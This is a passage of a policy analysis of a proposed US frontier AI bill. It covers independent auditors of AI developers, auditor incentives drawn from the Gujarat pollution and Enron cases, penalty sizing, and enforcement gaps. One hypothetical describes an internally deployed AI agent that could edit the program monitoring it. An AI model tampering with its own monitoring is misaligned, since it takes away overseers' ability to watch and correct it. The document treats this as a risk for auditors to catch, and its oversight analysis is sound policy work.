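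That second finding is awkward because an IVO would earn its fees from the industry. The bill prohibits a compliance auditor and its client from having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits payment that depends on the result. It applies neither ban to IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. Congress should extend both bans to IVOs in the statute. It could also limit a developer's freedom to replace an IVO after a critical report, which the bill doesn't do.

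IVO assessments would start slowly. If the President signed the bill on 1 March 2027, and the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to take a client a year later, very large developers would have until 1 March 2029 to hire an IVO. The first assessment report might not arrive until 1 September 2029.

Suppose the IVO has access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and finds that an AI agent used inside the company could edit the program that monitors it. The IVO recommends moving the monitor to separate computers, and on 1 September it sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The report must also describe any important limits on the IVO's access.

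By 15 September the developer must tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do, and it promises to move the monitor within six months. By 22 September the IVO must give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate, and it says six months is too long. By 1 October the developer must send the Under Secretary its response, including the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

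The public might never learn that the IVO rejected the six-month plan. The duty to publish covers the assessment report but not the later opinion, or the supplemental reports that an IVO must file within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to publish redacted versions of the opinion and the supplemental reports.

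The 72-hour period for referring an imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce begins only when the IVO decides the danger is imminent. An IVO afraid of losing its client could delay that decision by continuing to ask for more tests.

The Under Secretary's best protection against a lenient IVO is the power to order extra assessments at any time. The office can use them to reproduce earlier findings, check whether a developer made a recommended correction, or examine new risks after an incident. It could probably have a different IVO repeat the work. But the bill doesn't require the office to have any minimum share of assessments repeated, and the power doesn't cover compliance audits.

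### Can losing a license replace being sued?

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if its plan was materially misleading, it seriously failed to follow the plan, it breached its duties under the act, it lost its independence, or its methods became obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the license if a model that the IVO verified lacked acceptable protection, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

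An IVO would face little other legal risk. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting anything in their reports, but its fines for assessment violations apply only to developers. It also makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. A power company that lost $5 billion in an AI-run cyberattack could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately lied. Victims who can sue must prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and they can't demand the IVO's documents until a judge has had a chance to dismiss the case.

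There is a reasonable argument for giving IVOs some protection from lawsuits. A small testing organization could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so the right to sue it might be worth little to victims. Without protection, insurers might refuse to cover IVOs, and the best testers might stay out of the market. The developer, which usually has far more money, would get no immunity under this clause.

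The threat of losing its license can deter an IVO only if the government is likely to notice bad work. Suppose an IVO makes $3 million a year in profit and expects to stay in business for ten years, so losing its license would cost it about $30 million. If one lenient report would save a contract worth $2 million in profit and carry a 5% chance of losing the license, the expected loss is $1.5 million, which is less than the contract is worth. If repeat checks raise the chance to 20%, the expected loss rises to $6 million, and the IVO would be better off giving up the contract.

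Revocation also doesn't compensate victims, and it comes too late if officials discover the bad assessment only after a disaster, so it can't fully replace liability. Congress could keep the immunity for honest mistakes but fine IVOs for knowingly false reports and let victims of such reports recover damages up to the limit of a required insurance policy.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their air and water pollution three times a year.

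The system already had safeguards that would seem credible in an AI law. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for a false report. But factories chose and paid the auditors, and the usual price was suspiciously low. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently saved money by not taking the measurements.

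The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
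- In the second year, they paid auditors according to accuracy. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat checks at the same factories found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of their particle readings just under the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

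The four changes together cut these false reports by about 80%. The effect also appeared when the researchers compared the same firms' work under the two systems, so it was not simply a result of using more honest auditors. An audit firm could report accurately at one factory and leniently at another in the same season.

Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the usual spread of readings. The estimate is somewhat fragile, since it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers reduce the influence of the most extreme readings. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within pollution limits barely changed.

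The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly over. Accurate audits changed behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. An accurate IVO report might change a developer's behavior much less, because the Under Secretary could not order the developer to fix what the IVO found.

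Duflo and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not test it by random assignment. They also warn that the people doing the repeat checks might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. They roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits.

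AI assessments require more judgment than pollution readings. A second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same instrument, but two IVOs might honestly disagree about how to weigh a model's benefits. Repeat checks would therefore work best on factual claims, such as whether a promised test took place. Random assignment is also harder when there are few auditors and a new one needs months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for that kind of work.

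Congress could still copy most of the reform. Developers could pay into a central fund, and the Under Secretary could assign each one an IVO for three years, after removing candidates with conflicts of interest. If eight developers each paid $5 million a year, the fund would have $40 million a year for assessments. Another IVO could repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the factual checks. Developers would still pay for their audits, but they could no longer choose a friendly auditor.

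### What changed after Enron?

American companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, but since 2002 those auditors have had a regulator. Before that, accounting firms mostly policed themselves by reviewing one another's work. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audits and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. A few weeks later, Andersen announced that it had passed a review by a rival firm, Deloitte.

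Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Its inspectors check parts of completed audits every year at the largest firms and at least every three years at the others. The act also banned auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, and made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, although Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favor of that.

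Oversight seems to have improved audits. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the reform, and that they had generally done worse work than those who stayed. Their former clients' new auditors were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business. Many rules changed at once, so this before-and-after comparison can't show how much the board's inspections contributed.

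Some governments refused to let the board inspect auditors on their territory, even when those auditors' clients sold shares in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors the board could inspect were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls than auditors it couldn't. The threat of inspection therefore appears to improve audits even when the client pays the auditor.

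Inspecting auditors helps only to a limited extent. In 2023, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed. Inspectors often choose risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. KPMG also paid $50 million in 2019 after its staff used leaked information about which audits the board planned to inspect. An AI office that ordered surprise assessments would have to keep its list of planned assessments secret.

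Andersen's collapse in 2002 also left only four very large accounting firms. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had helped clients evade taxes, prosecutors agreed to defer the case, partly out of concern about losing another firm. The Under Secretary could have the same problem if two or three IVOs served all the very large developers. An office that could impose fines and temporarily ban individual staff would have less need to threaten the whole firm.

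### Who could do the work now?

Fathom, which developed the IVO model, argues that legislators can't write testing rules fast enough to keep up with AI. Fathom proposes that the government set one public standard and license competing organizations, which could keep improving their methods. The government could revoke the license of any organization whose work "does not hold up in the field".

Competition among auditors could produce more lenient tests as well as better ones. Gujarat had dozens of competing audit firms, and competition seems to have driven prices below the cost of an honest audit. Developers would want an IVO that was quick, discreet and easy to satisfy. Fathom's model could work if the government rechecked assessments often enough that accuracy was an IVO's best way to stay in business. The bill gives the office the power to recheck assessments but doesn't guarantee it the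 money.

MeriTalk reports a more basic objection from Gottheimer, who says outside testers lack capacity and security clearances. No organization has a federal license to serve as an IVO yet because the bill hasn't passed. Nobody has published a full count of those that could serve, but the known record gives a rough idea of the number.

At least seven private organizations have experience relevant to auditing AI developers. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 credits outside tests by METR (autonomy), Apollo Research (deception), SecureBio (biology) and Pattern Labs (hacking). Redwood Research and CrowdStrike worked on the Hugging Face case, and Gray Swan tests safeguards. Most of these organizations specialize in one or two kinds of danger, and none has publicly shown that it can assess all of them as well as a company's governance. The large accounting firms could supply many staff for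 compliance audits but have less experience with dangerous models.

The bill lets an IVO hire subcontractors for parts of an assessment, so a partnership of specialists could cover the whole job. But there might not be enough specialists. If each of eight developers needed a team of ten, the IVOs would need 80 specialists and would be competing with the developers and the government to hire them. The independence rule could shrink the pool further, depending on how strictly the Under Secretary treated past employment at AI companies or gifts such as free computing.

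Gottheimer is right about clearances for some of the work, because an IVO without them can't compare a model's answers with classified weapons data. But private contractors routinely get clearances when a government agency sponsors them, so Congress could have Commerce sponsor a few people at each IVO or leave classified tests to the national laboratories. His point about capacity also applies to the government, since its AI testing center is small. Private testers seem more useful for reading records and interviewing staff over many months, since a 30-day review by the National Security Agency would leave little time for that work.

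The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs. The first report would be due a year after enactment. No IVO might have a client by then, but the office could still warn Congress if there were too few IVOs.

### California's voluntary version

California has already created a state version of the IVO but does not require anyone to use it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The law covers AI systems in general, not only frontier models.

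An IVO in California may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must stay free of the company's control and report to the state each year on its methods and any changes in its funding that bear on its independence. The state must also convene working groups on the criteria, and these must include engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology well, but they will help set the rules for their own companies' future auditors.

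A developer might hire an IVO to reassure customers or prepare for a lawsuit. Under SB 813, a court may consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't settle whether the company is liable. That seems a better balance than the federal bill's broad immunity, although the two laws protect different parties. SB 813 gives IVOs no special protection from lawsuits.

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called SB 813 a first-in-the-nation framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. It is weaker than the January draft. That draft would have created a separate state commission on AI safety, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which lists Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom accepts no corporate donations, but it has promoted the same idea in Sacramento and Washington, so legislators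 should also hear from people with no attachment to that idea.

AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A registry can help companies find auditors and the state see who is doing audits, but it can't show whether an audit was accurate unless somebody checks. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis of an earlier draft, *AB 1405* (2025), described a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct and cited the agency's estimate that the program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

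Both California laws might survive the FRONTIER Act's original preemption clause, which bars new obligations on AI developers. SB 813 imposes none, and AB 1405 is aimed at auditors. Illinois's mandatory yearly audit would be at much greater risk of preemption.

### Evaluators with desks at the company

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators to their offices, which would go further than either California law requires. An evaluator who is there every day could notice a skipped test or a disabled monitor months before the next formal assessment. The evaluator would also depend less on records the company had selected, and that dependence was a problem early in METR's investigation at OpenAI.

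But working so closely with a company can make an evaluator less independent. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Bank regulators have had a similar problem with examiners stationed inside large banks. In a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the finance professor David Beim found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

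Congress could replace these voluntary pledges by making embedded evaluators part of the IVO system, since the bill already gives IVOs access for "ongoing monitoring". The Under Secretary could choose the evaluators and move them to another company every two or three years. They would also need a right to report serious concerns to the government without asking the company first.

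## How large must penalties be?

The FRONTIER Act's main penalty, up to $1 million a day, is probably large enough to make developers file routine reports on time. But it is too small to keep the biggest companies from profiting by hiding a serious danger, unless the government is likely to find out and win in court.

### When does breaking the law pay?

The economist Gary Becker supplied the usual starting point. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), he assumes that a person breaks a law when doing so promises more than any other use of the same time and money. For a company that cares only about profit, a penalty therefore deters a violation if

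*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the company ends up paying, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *G* is what the company gains from the violation. If hiding a bad test result is worth $20 million and the company has a one-in-four chance of paying, the penalty has to exceed $80 million.

The chance of paying a penalty is lower than the chance of detection, because the government also has to sue and prove its case. If officials notice half of all false reports, sue in half of those cases, and win 80% of the lawsuits, a company that lies pays only 20% of the time.

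In principle, Congress could make up for weak detection by raising the penalty, which costs less than hiring investigators. But a company can't pay more than it has, and a judge may hesitate to impose a ruinous fine for what looks like a paperwork error. Becker mentions that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of punishment affects offenders more than its severity does, though he found no prominent theory that explained why.

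Nobody knows *G*, either. A developer can only guess how many customers it would lose over a bad test result, and a regulator knows even less. If exposure would also cost the company *R* in lost business, the condition becomes *p* × (*F* + *R*) > *G*, which makes deterrence easier. But fear of bad publicity is often why a company hides a result, so it increases *G* too. The manager who decides whether to disclose may also have a bonus that depends on the release date, and may have left by the time the company pays a fine.

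### What $1 million a day would deter

Suppose a developer has annualized revenue of $47 billion, a plausible figure for one of the largest AI companies in 2026. It takes in about $129 million a day, so a $1 million daily penalty is about 0.8% of that. The table's figures are for one continuing violation at the maximum penalty, although a court could impose less.

| Length of violation | Maximum penalty | Largest gain it deters if the chance of paying is 10% | Largest gain it deters if the chance of paying is 50% |
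|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $30 million | $3 million | $15 million |
| One year | $365 million | $36.5 million | $182.5 million |

These are small sums for such a company. Suppose a new model will bring in a tenth of the company's revenue, and half of that is profit. If reporting a dangerous test result honestly would delay the release by 30 days, the company would lose about $193 million in profit. If it had a 50% chance of being penalized for hiding the result, the penalty would have to exceed $386 million to make honesty the better choice. If the chance were 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $1.9 billion. A full year of daily penalties would come to slightly less than $386 million.

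The same $1 million is a large penalty for a small developer. A company that had trained one frontier model and had revenue of $20 million a year would face a maximum daily penalty of about 18 times its daily revenue. A month's delay in publishing a transparency report could cost it more than a year's revenue. A judge would almost certainly impose less, but the bill doesn't require judges to consider a company's size, or the harm or gain from the violation.

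### A fixed sum or a share of revenue?

The European Union's AI Act caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $47 billion in turnover, the cap is $1.41 billion. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty for a single violation would take almost four years to reach that amount. A $1.41 billion fine would deter the $193 million lie whenever the company's chance of paying it exceeded about 14%.

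However, the $47 billion in the example is a run rate, not turnover. A run rate takes revenue from a recent period, often a month, and projects it over a year, while turnover is the company's revenue in its last financial year. A fast-growing developer with a $47 billion run rate might have only $15 billion in turnover, which would put the EU's ceiling at $450 million. For a violation that lasts a year, the American maximum is higher than the European one if the company's turnover is below about $12 billion.

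An old argument against charging rich offenders more is that punishment should equal the damage done, whoever did it. David Friedman's *Reflections on Optimal Punishment* (1981) explains that economic analysis seems to favor this principle because it would prevent only those offenses that harm society more than they benefit the offender. The paper then shows that this principle and the alternative, "enough punishment to deter", are both special cases of a more general rule, under which the right punishment may be higher or lower than the damage.

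The damage principle makes sense for late reports. If a three-day delay harms nobody, a huge fine would only make companies rush out bad reports. The principle makes less sense for deliberate lies, because society has no interest in letting a company lie whenever lying is profitable enough. The gain from a lie usually grows with the business it protects, so a share of revenue is a reasonable but crude way to set the maximum fine. Congress could let courts take away the company's gain from the lie on top of any fine.

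### How many violations are there?

The version of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives has three main civil penalties.

| Violation | Maximum | Share of daily revenue at a $47 billion run rate | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the disclosure or assessment rules | $1 million per violation per day | 0.8% | $30 million |
| Failing to register, giving false registration information or not paying the fee | $10,000 a day | 0.008% | $300,000 |
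| Disobeying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | 7.8% | $300 million |

The registration penalty is ten times New York's but still tiny for a large developer. A court order would be a stronger sanction. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without registering, so the Attorney General could probably get a court to order an unregistered developer to stop.

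The penalty for disobeying an emergency order may not be enough by itself either. If the forbidden model earned 30% of the company's revenue, or about $39 million a day, the company could pay the $10 million and still make much more money than if it had obeyed. But anyone who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, can go to prison for up to ten years. Prison would probably worry an executive much more than the fine.

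Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would set penalties of up to $2 million a day, and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). These are double the FRONTIER Act's penalties but could still be less than a very profitable model earns. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act may change that act's figures.

How a court counts violations can matter more than the penalty amount set by the statute. Suppose a company publishes a transparency report with three statements it knows are false and leaves it online for 100 days.

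| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The act of publishing the report | 1 | $1 million |
| Each day the report stays online | 100 | $100 million |
| Each false statement on each day | 300 | $300 million |

The bill makes each day of a continuing violation a separate violation, but it doesn't specify whether a false statement is a continuing violation. It forbids a developer to "make" an inaccurate statement, which sounds like a single event. It also forbids a developer to "convey a false impression", which a report could do for as long as people can read it. Congress could remove the doubt by adding that a false statement is a continuing violation until the developer corrects it.

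Counting each act as a separate violation raises the maximum penalty but doesn't necessarily raise what a company pays. In 1981 a federal appeals court agreed that Reader's Digest had violated an FTC order with each of nearly 18 million mailings. At $10,000 per violation, the maximum was almost $180 billion, but the magazine's publisher paid $1.75 million.

### Late, missing, careless or false

A disclosure can fail in four quite different ways, and the FRONTIER Act treats some of them oddly.

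| Failure | Example | Treatment in the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Late | An incident report arrives a week after the 72-hour deadline | Up to $7 million, with no need to prove fault |
| Missing | The developer never reports the incident | Up to $1 million a day until it does |
| Careless | An employee copies the wrong score into a transparency report | No penalty under the false-statement ban |
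| Knowingly false | The company reports a test it never ran | Up to $1 million, perhaps for each day |

Section 4 bans false statements only when they appear in transparency reports and the company knows they are false. Its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith adds little, since a company that lies can hardly be acting in good faith.

California's SB 53 has the same exception but omits the word "knowingly". It bans any materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages that risk. A claim in a blog post or an interview could count. If a company honestly but unreasonably believed that its model had passed a test, it could be liable in California but not under the federal ban. The federal ban is broader in one way, because it doesn't require the falsehood to be material.

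Elsewhere, the federal bill punishes mistakes without requiring proof that the developer knew about them. A very large developer that makes a material misstatement in its response to an IVO's assessment can owe up to $1 million a day, even if the error was careless. Large developers must also comply with their own frameworks, and even an accidental breach is a violation. So a company could be penalized for accidentally missing a promised test but not for carelessly telling the public that the test had gone well.

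Proving what a company knew is also hard. In the biological-weapons example, the engineers might have known that the test counted refusals as wrong answers, while the person writing the report did not. Some courts have combined what different employees knew, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to do that in a fraud case.

Congress could borrow the definition of "knowingly" from the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. That definition includes reckless disregard for the truth and deliberate ignorance of it. An executive who avoided reading the test records could then be as liable as one who read them and lied. The AI law could also impose a much smaller penalty for ordinary carelessness, to give companies a reason to check their figures.

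Late and missing reports need different penalties too. A modest daily charge should be enough for a late framework, because anyone can see that it hasn't been published. A missing incident report may never come to light, so the penalty must be much larger to offset the low chance of paying it.

### What Cruise paid for an incomplete report

Cruise, a driverless car company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), left the worst part of a crash out of two of its reports to the federal government. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. A federal order required companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash, but neither report mentioned the dragging. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, discovered the omission when it watched video it had requested from Cruise.

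Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also paid $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving the agency a false record to influence the investigation, according to the Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That payment was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps its promises. California's utilities regulator had already fined Cruise $112,500. The three penalties total about $2.1 million. SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) reports that the injured woman received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

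The business losses were far larger than the fines. California revoked Cruise's license, and the company suspended driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Fortune (2024). GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Nobody can say how much of this resulted from the misleading reports rather than from the crash itself or the cost of running robotaxis. A regulator shouldn't count on such losses to deter an AI developer, because they occur only if the truth comes out.

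Besides imposing a fine, NHTSA's order required Cruise to report the miles its cars drove, its software updates and its traffic violations, and to meet with the agency every quarter, for two years with an option for a third. Cruise also had to explain how it measured safety. If an AI developer filed a misleading report, a similar order could require it to hand over its test logs, which would make any later misleading report more likely to be caught.

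GM itself forfeited $900 million in 2015 after admitting that it had failed to disclose a deadly defect to its customers and to NHTSA, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. It also had to accept an independent monitor. The forfeiture was 450 times what Cruise paid the federal government, in a much deadlier case. It was still less than 1% of GM's revenue that year, about the same share as a penalty of $1 million a day takes from the developer in the example.

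The Under Secretary would have found it harder than NHTSA did to catch Cruise, because the FRONTIER Act gives the office no general power to demand evidence like the crash video. A penalty for an incomplete report doesn't deter much if only the company has the complete record.

### Should an executive sign the report?

Shareholders pay a company's fines, while the people who approved a false report may lose nothing. One remedy is to make a senior executive certify each report. The FRONTIER Act requires signed certifications from the lead compliance auditor and the IVO's lead partner, but not from anyone at the developer.

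Financial reporting provides a model. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company have had to certify its financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the violation was willful. Signing also makes it harder for executives to say nobody told them about a problem, so they have a reason to ask their staff.

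Convictions are still difficult. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under this provision, although five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty in the same fraud. Certification may also push companies to choose a junior executive to take the blame, so an AI law should require the chief executive and the head of safety to certify that they made a reasonable inquiry and know of no material error or omission. It should not require them to certify that a frontier model is safe, because no one could do so honestly.

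Under existing criminal law, someone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. That law should cover incident reports and internal-use summaries, which the FRONTIER Act's own ban leaves out. It is less certain to cover a transparency report that the company only posts on its website.

For a felony, a company can generally be fined up to the greatest of $500,000, twice its gain, or twice the victims' loss. By Becker's rule, a fine of twice the gain deters a lie only if the chance of paying it is above 50%. Prosecutors have to prove the case beyond a reasonable doubt, which lowers that chance. Most of the deterrence therefore comes from prison sentences, because executives have to serve those themselves.

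### Rewards for owning up

Companies often discover their own violations before anyone else does, and whether they confess depends on how much confessing reduces the penalty. If a company that confesses pays a fraction *d* of the penalty, confessing saves it money on average only when *d* is smaller than *p*, its chance of having to pay if it stays silent. The discount must therefore be more than 50% if that chance is 50%, and more than 90% if it is 10%.

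Daily penalties make the problem worse. Suppose a company realizes it should have reported an incident 100 days ago. Reporting it now exposes the company to a penalty of up to $100 million. If staying silent carries a 10% chance of having to pay, the expected penalty is only $10 million so far, rising by $100,000 a day. Congress could fix this by capping the penalty at a few days' worth for a company that reports an overdue incident before the government asks about it.

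The Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a penalty for a company that finds a violation through regular audits, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. It can still collect any money the company saved by breaking the law. The same approach would suit careless errors in AI reports. Deliberate lies shouldn't qualify, although prosecutors may still show leniency. When officials resolved Cruise's case, they cited its prompt internal investigation and offer to cooperate, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

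### Will companies just write less?

Heavy penalties for broken promises give lawyers a reason to make the promises vague. Suppose a company promises ten days of outside testing before every release, and a busy team has a 5% chance of accidentally falling short. If the company then has a 50% chance of paying a $30 million penalty, the promise costs it an average of $750,000 per release, while a promise to test "as appropriate" costs nothing. OpenAI's dispute with The Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much latitude an ambiguous sentence can give a company.

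Lower penalties would reduce the risk to companies of making precise promises, but also the risk of lying. A better way to reduce vagueness would be for the Under Secretary to require every framework to state who tests a model, for how long and what result would stop a release, and to treat a document without those details as missing. Penalties could also be small for accidental breaches that companies quickly disclosed and fixed, so that a vague sentence would carry more risk than a specific promise that a company occasionally failed to keep.

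### Fines after *SEC v. Jarkesy*

Congress could make violators more likely to pay by letting the Under Secretary impose fines directly, as many agencies do. But the Supreme Court limited that option in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had tried George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, before one of its own administrative judges, found that he had misled investors, and ordered him and his firm to pay $300,000. The Court held 6–3 that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury trial, because the SEC's claim closely resembled an ordinary fraud lawsuit and the penalty was meant to punish.

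A fine for a false transparency report would closely resemble the securities fraud penalty in *Jarkesy*, so courts would probably strike it down if the office imposed it without a jury trial. A small fixed charge for late registration looks less like fraud, and *Jarkesy* didn't settle every case of that kind, so Congress would have a better argument for letting the office collect it. New York's office can impose registration fines itself because the Seventh Amendment doesn't bind the states.

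The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids the problem by sending penalty cases to federal court. A developer could ask for a jury to decide whether it broke the law, and the judge could then set the amount. The disadvantage is delay, which reduces the real cost of a fine. If a company earns 10% a year on its money, a $100 million fine paid four years later costs it only about $68 million in today's terms. Congress could add interest from the date of the violation so that companies don't gain by dragging out the case.

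## What happens if the federal agency does not enforce?

If federal officials choose not to enforce a disclosure law, a court will almost never make them. The FRONTIER Act's main safeguard is to let state attorneys general sue, but federal officials could block these suits by never writing the opt-in rules, or stall them by filing weaker cases of their own. Whistleblowers, private citizens and Congress could expose a violation, but under the bill none of them could penalize the developer.

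### Powers that nobody uses

Giving an agency more power doesn't guarantee that it will act. It may not be able to afford a long case against a company with better-paid lawyers, its officials may have come to share the industry's views, or the President may want to help the industry. These reasons are hard to tell apart from outside, because an official can always cite limited resources.

The Justice Department, which would bring the federal cases, has already opposed some AI regulation. In December 2025, Trump ordered it to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reported. The following April, xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, and the department joined the case against the state two weeks later. According to National Law Review, this was the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law under the order. Colorado agreed to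 pause enforcement and then replaced the law in May, before any court ruled on the merits. A developer deciding whether to file an embarrassing report would probably take this record into account, although the Colorado case was about discrimination rules and doesn't prove that the department would ignore a federal safety law.

Agencies can also be late. Trump's executive order directed the FTC to explain how consumer protection law applies to AI and when that law overrides state law. By 22 June the commission was more than two months late, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2026). On 1 July the FTC asked for comments on a draft. Outsiders generally can't sue over a deadline that exists only in an executive order.

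### Can a court make the government act?

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. The Court reasoned that an agency has to weigh its budget, priorities and chance of winning, and knows more about these than a judge does.

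Congress can overcome that presumption by stating clearly when an agency must act. The Court also left open whether judges could review a policy of nonenforcement so extreme that it amounted to abandoning the agency's legal duties. But an administration can avoid such review by declining cases one at a time without announcing a policy. States have no special right to challenge nonenforcement either. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court held that Texas and Louisiana couldn't sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants.

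People can more easily sue an agency for failing to carry out a specific duty. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups asked a court to make the Bureau of Land Management protect possible wilderness areas from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court refused, because a judge can order only a discrete action that the law requires. Even then, the judge can usually tell the agency to act but not what to decide.

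The table applies these cases to the FRONTIER Act. Anyone who sued would also have to show that the failure had harmed them.

| Failure | Could a court order action? |
|---|---|
| The Under Secretary misses the 180-day deadline for regulations | Yes, but it couldn't choose what they require |
| The Under Secretary ignores a state's complaint about a redaction for more than 30 days | Probably, if the state sues |
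| Staff don't read the incident reports | In theory, but an outsider would struggle to prove it |
| The Under Secretary doesn't send evidence to the Justice Department | No, because the bill creates no such duty |
| The U.S. Attorney General doesn't sue a developer | Almost certainly not |

Even a successful lawsuit over missed deadlines can take years to produce rules. In January 2011 Congress gave the FDA about 18 months to write several major food safety rules. The FDA missed the deadlines, and an advocacy group sued and won in 2013. The two sides then agreed on a schedule that ran into 2016.

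### How a state would bring a case

Suppose Ohio's attorney general wants to enforce the FRONTIER Act. The version before the House has two opt-ins, one for incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk, and another for reports and referrals from IVOs.

Both opt-ins depend on regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, with no deadline. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, a developer could argue that Ohio had not validly opted in and therefore couldn't sue. Ohio couldn't use *Norton* to compel the regulations, because "may" doesn't create a duty. Congress could fix this by letting an attorney general opt in with a letter.

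Once Ohio has opted in, it also receives a redacted copy of each large developer's compliance audit. It's less clear whether Ohio would see complete IVO reports. The opt-in clause seems to cover the full versions that IVOs send to the Under Secretary, but under another clause, developers send states redacted versions. Only federal officials have a right to the supporting materials. If Ohio thought a redaction was too broad, it could ask the Under Secretary to review it, but that is the same office whose inaction Ohio might be trying to correct.

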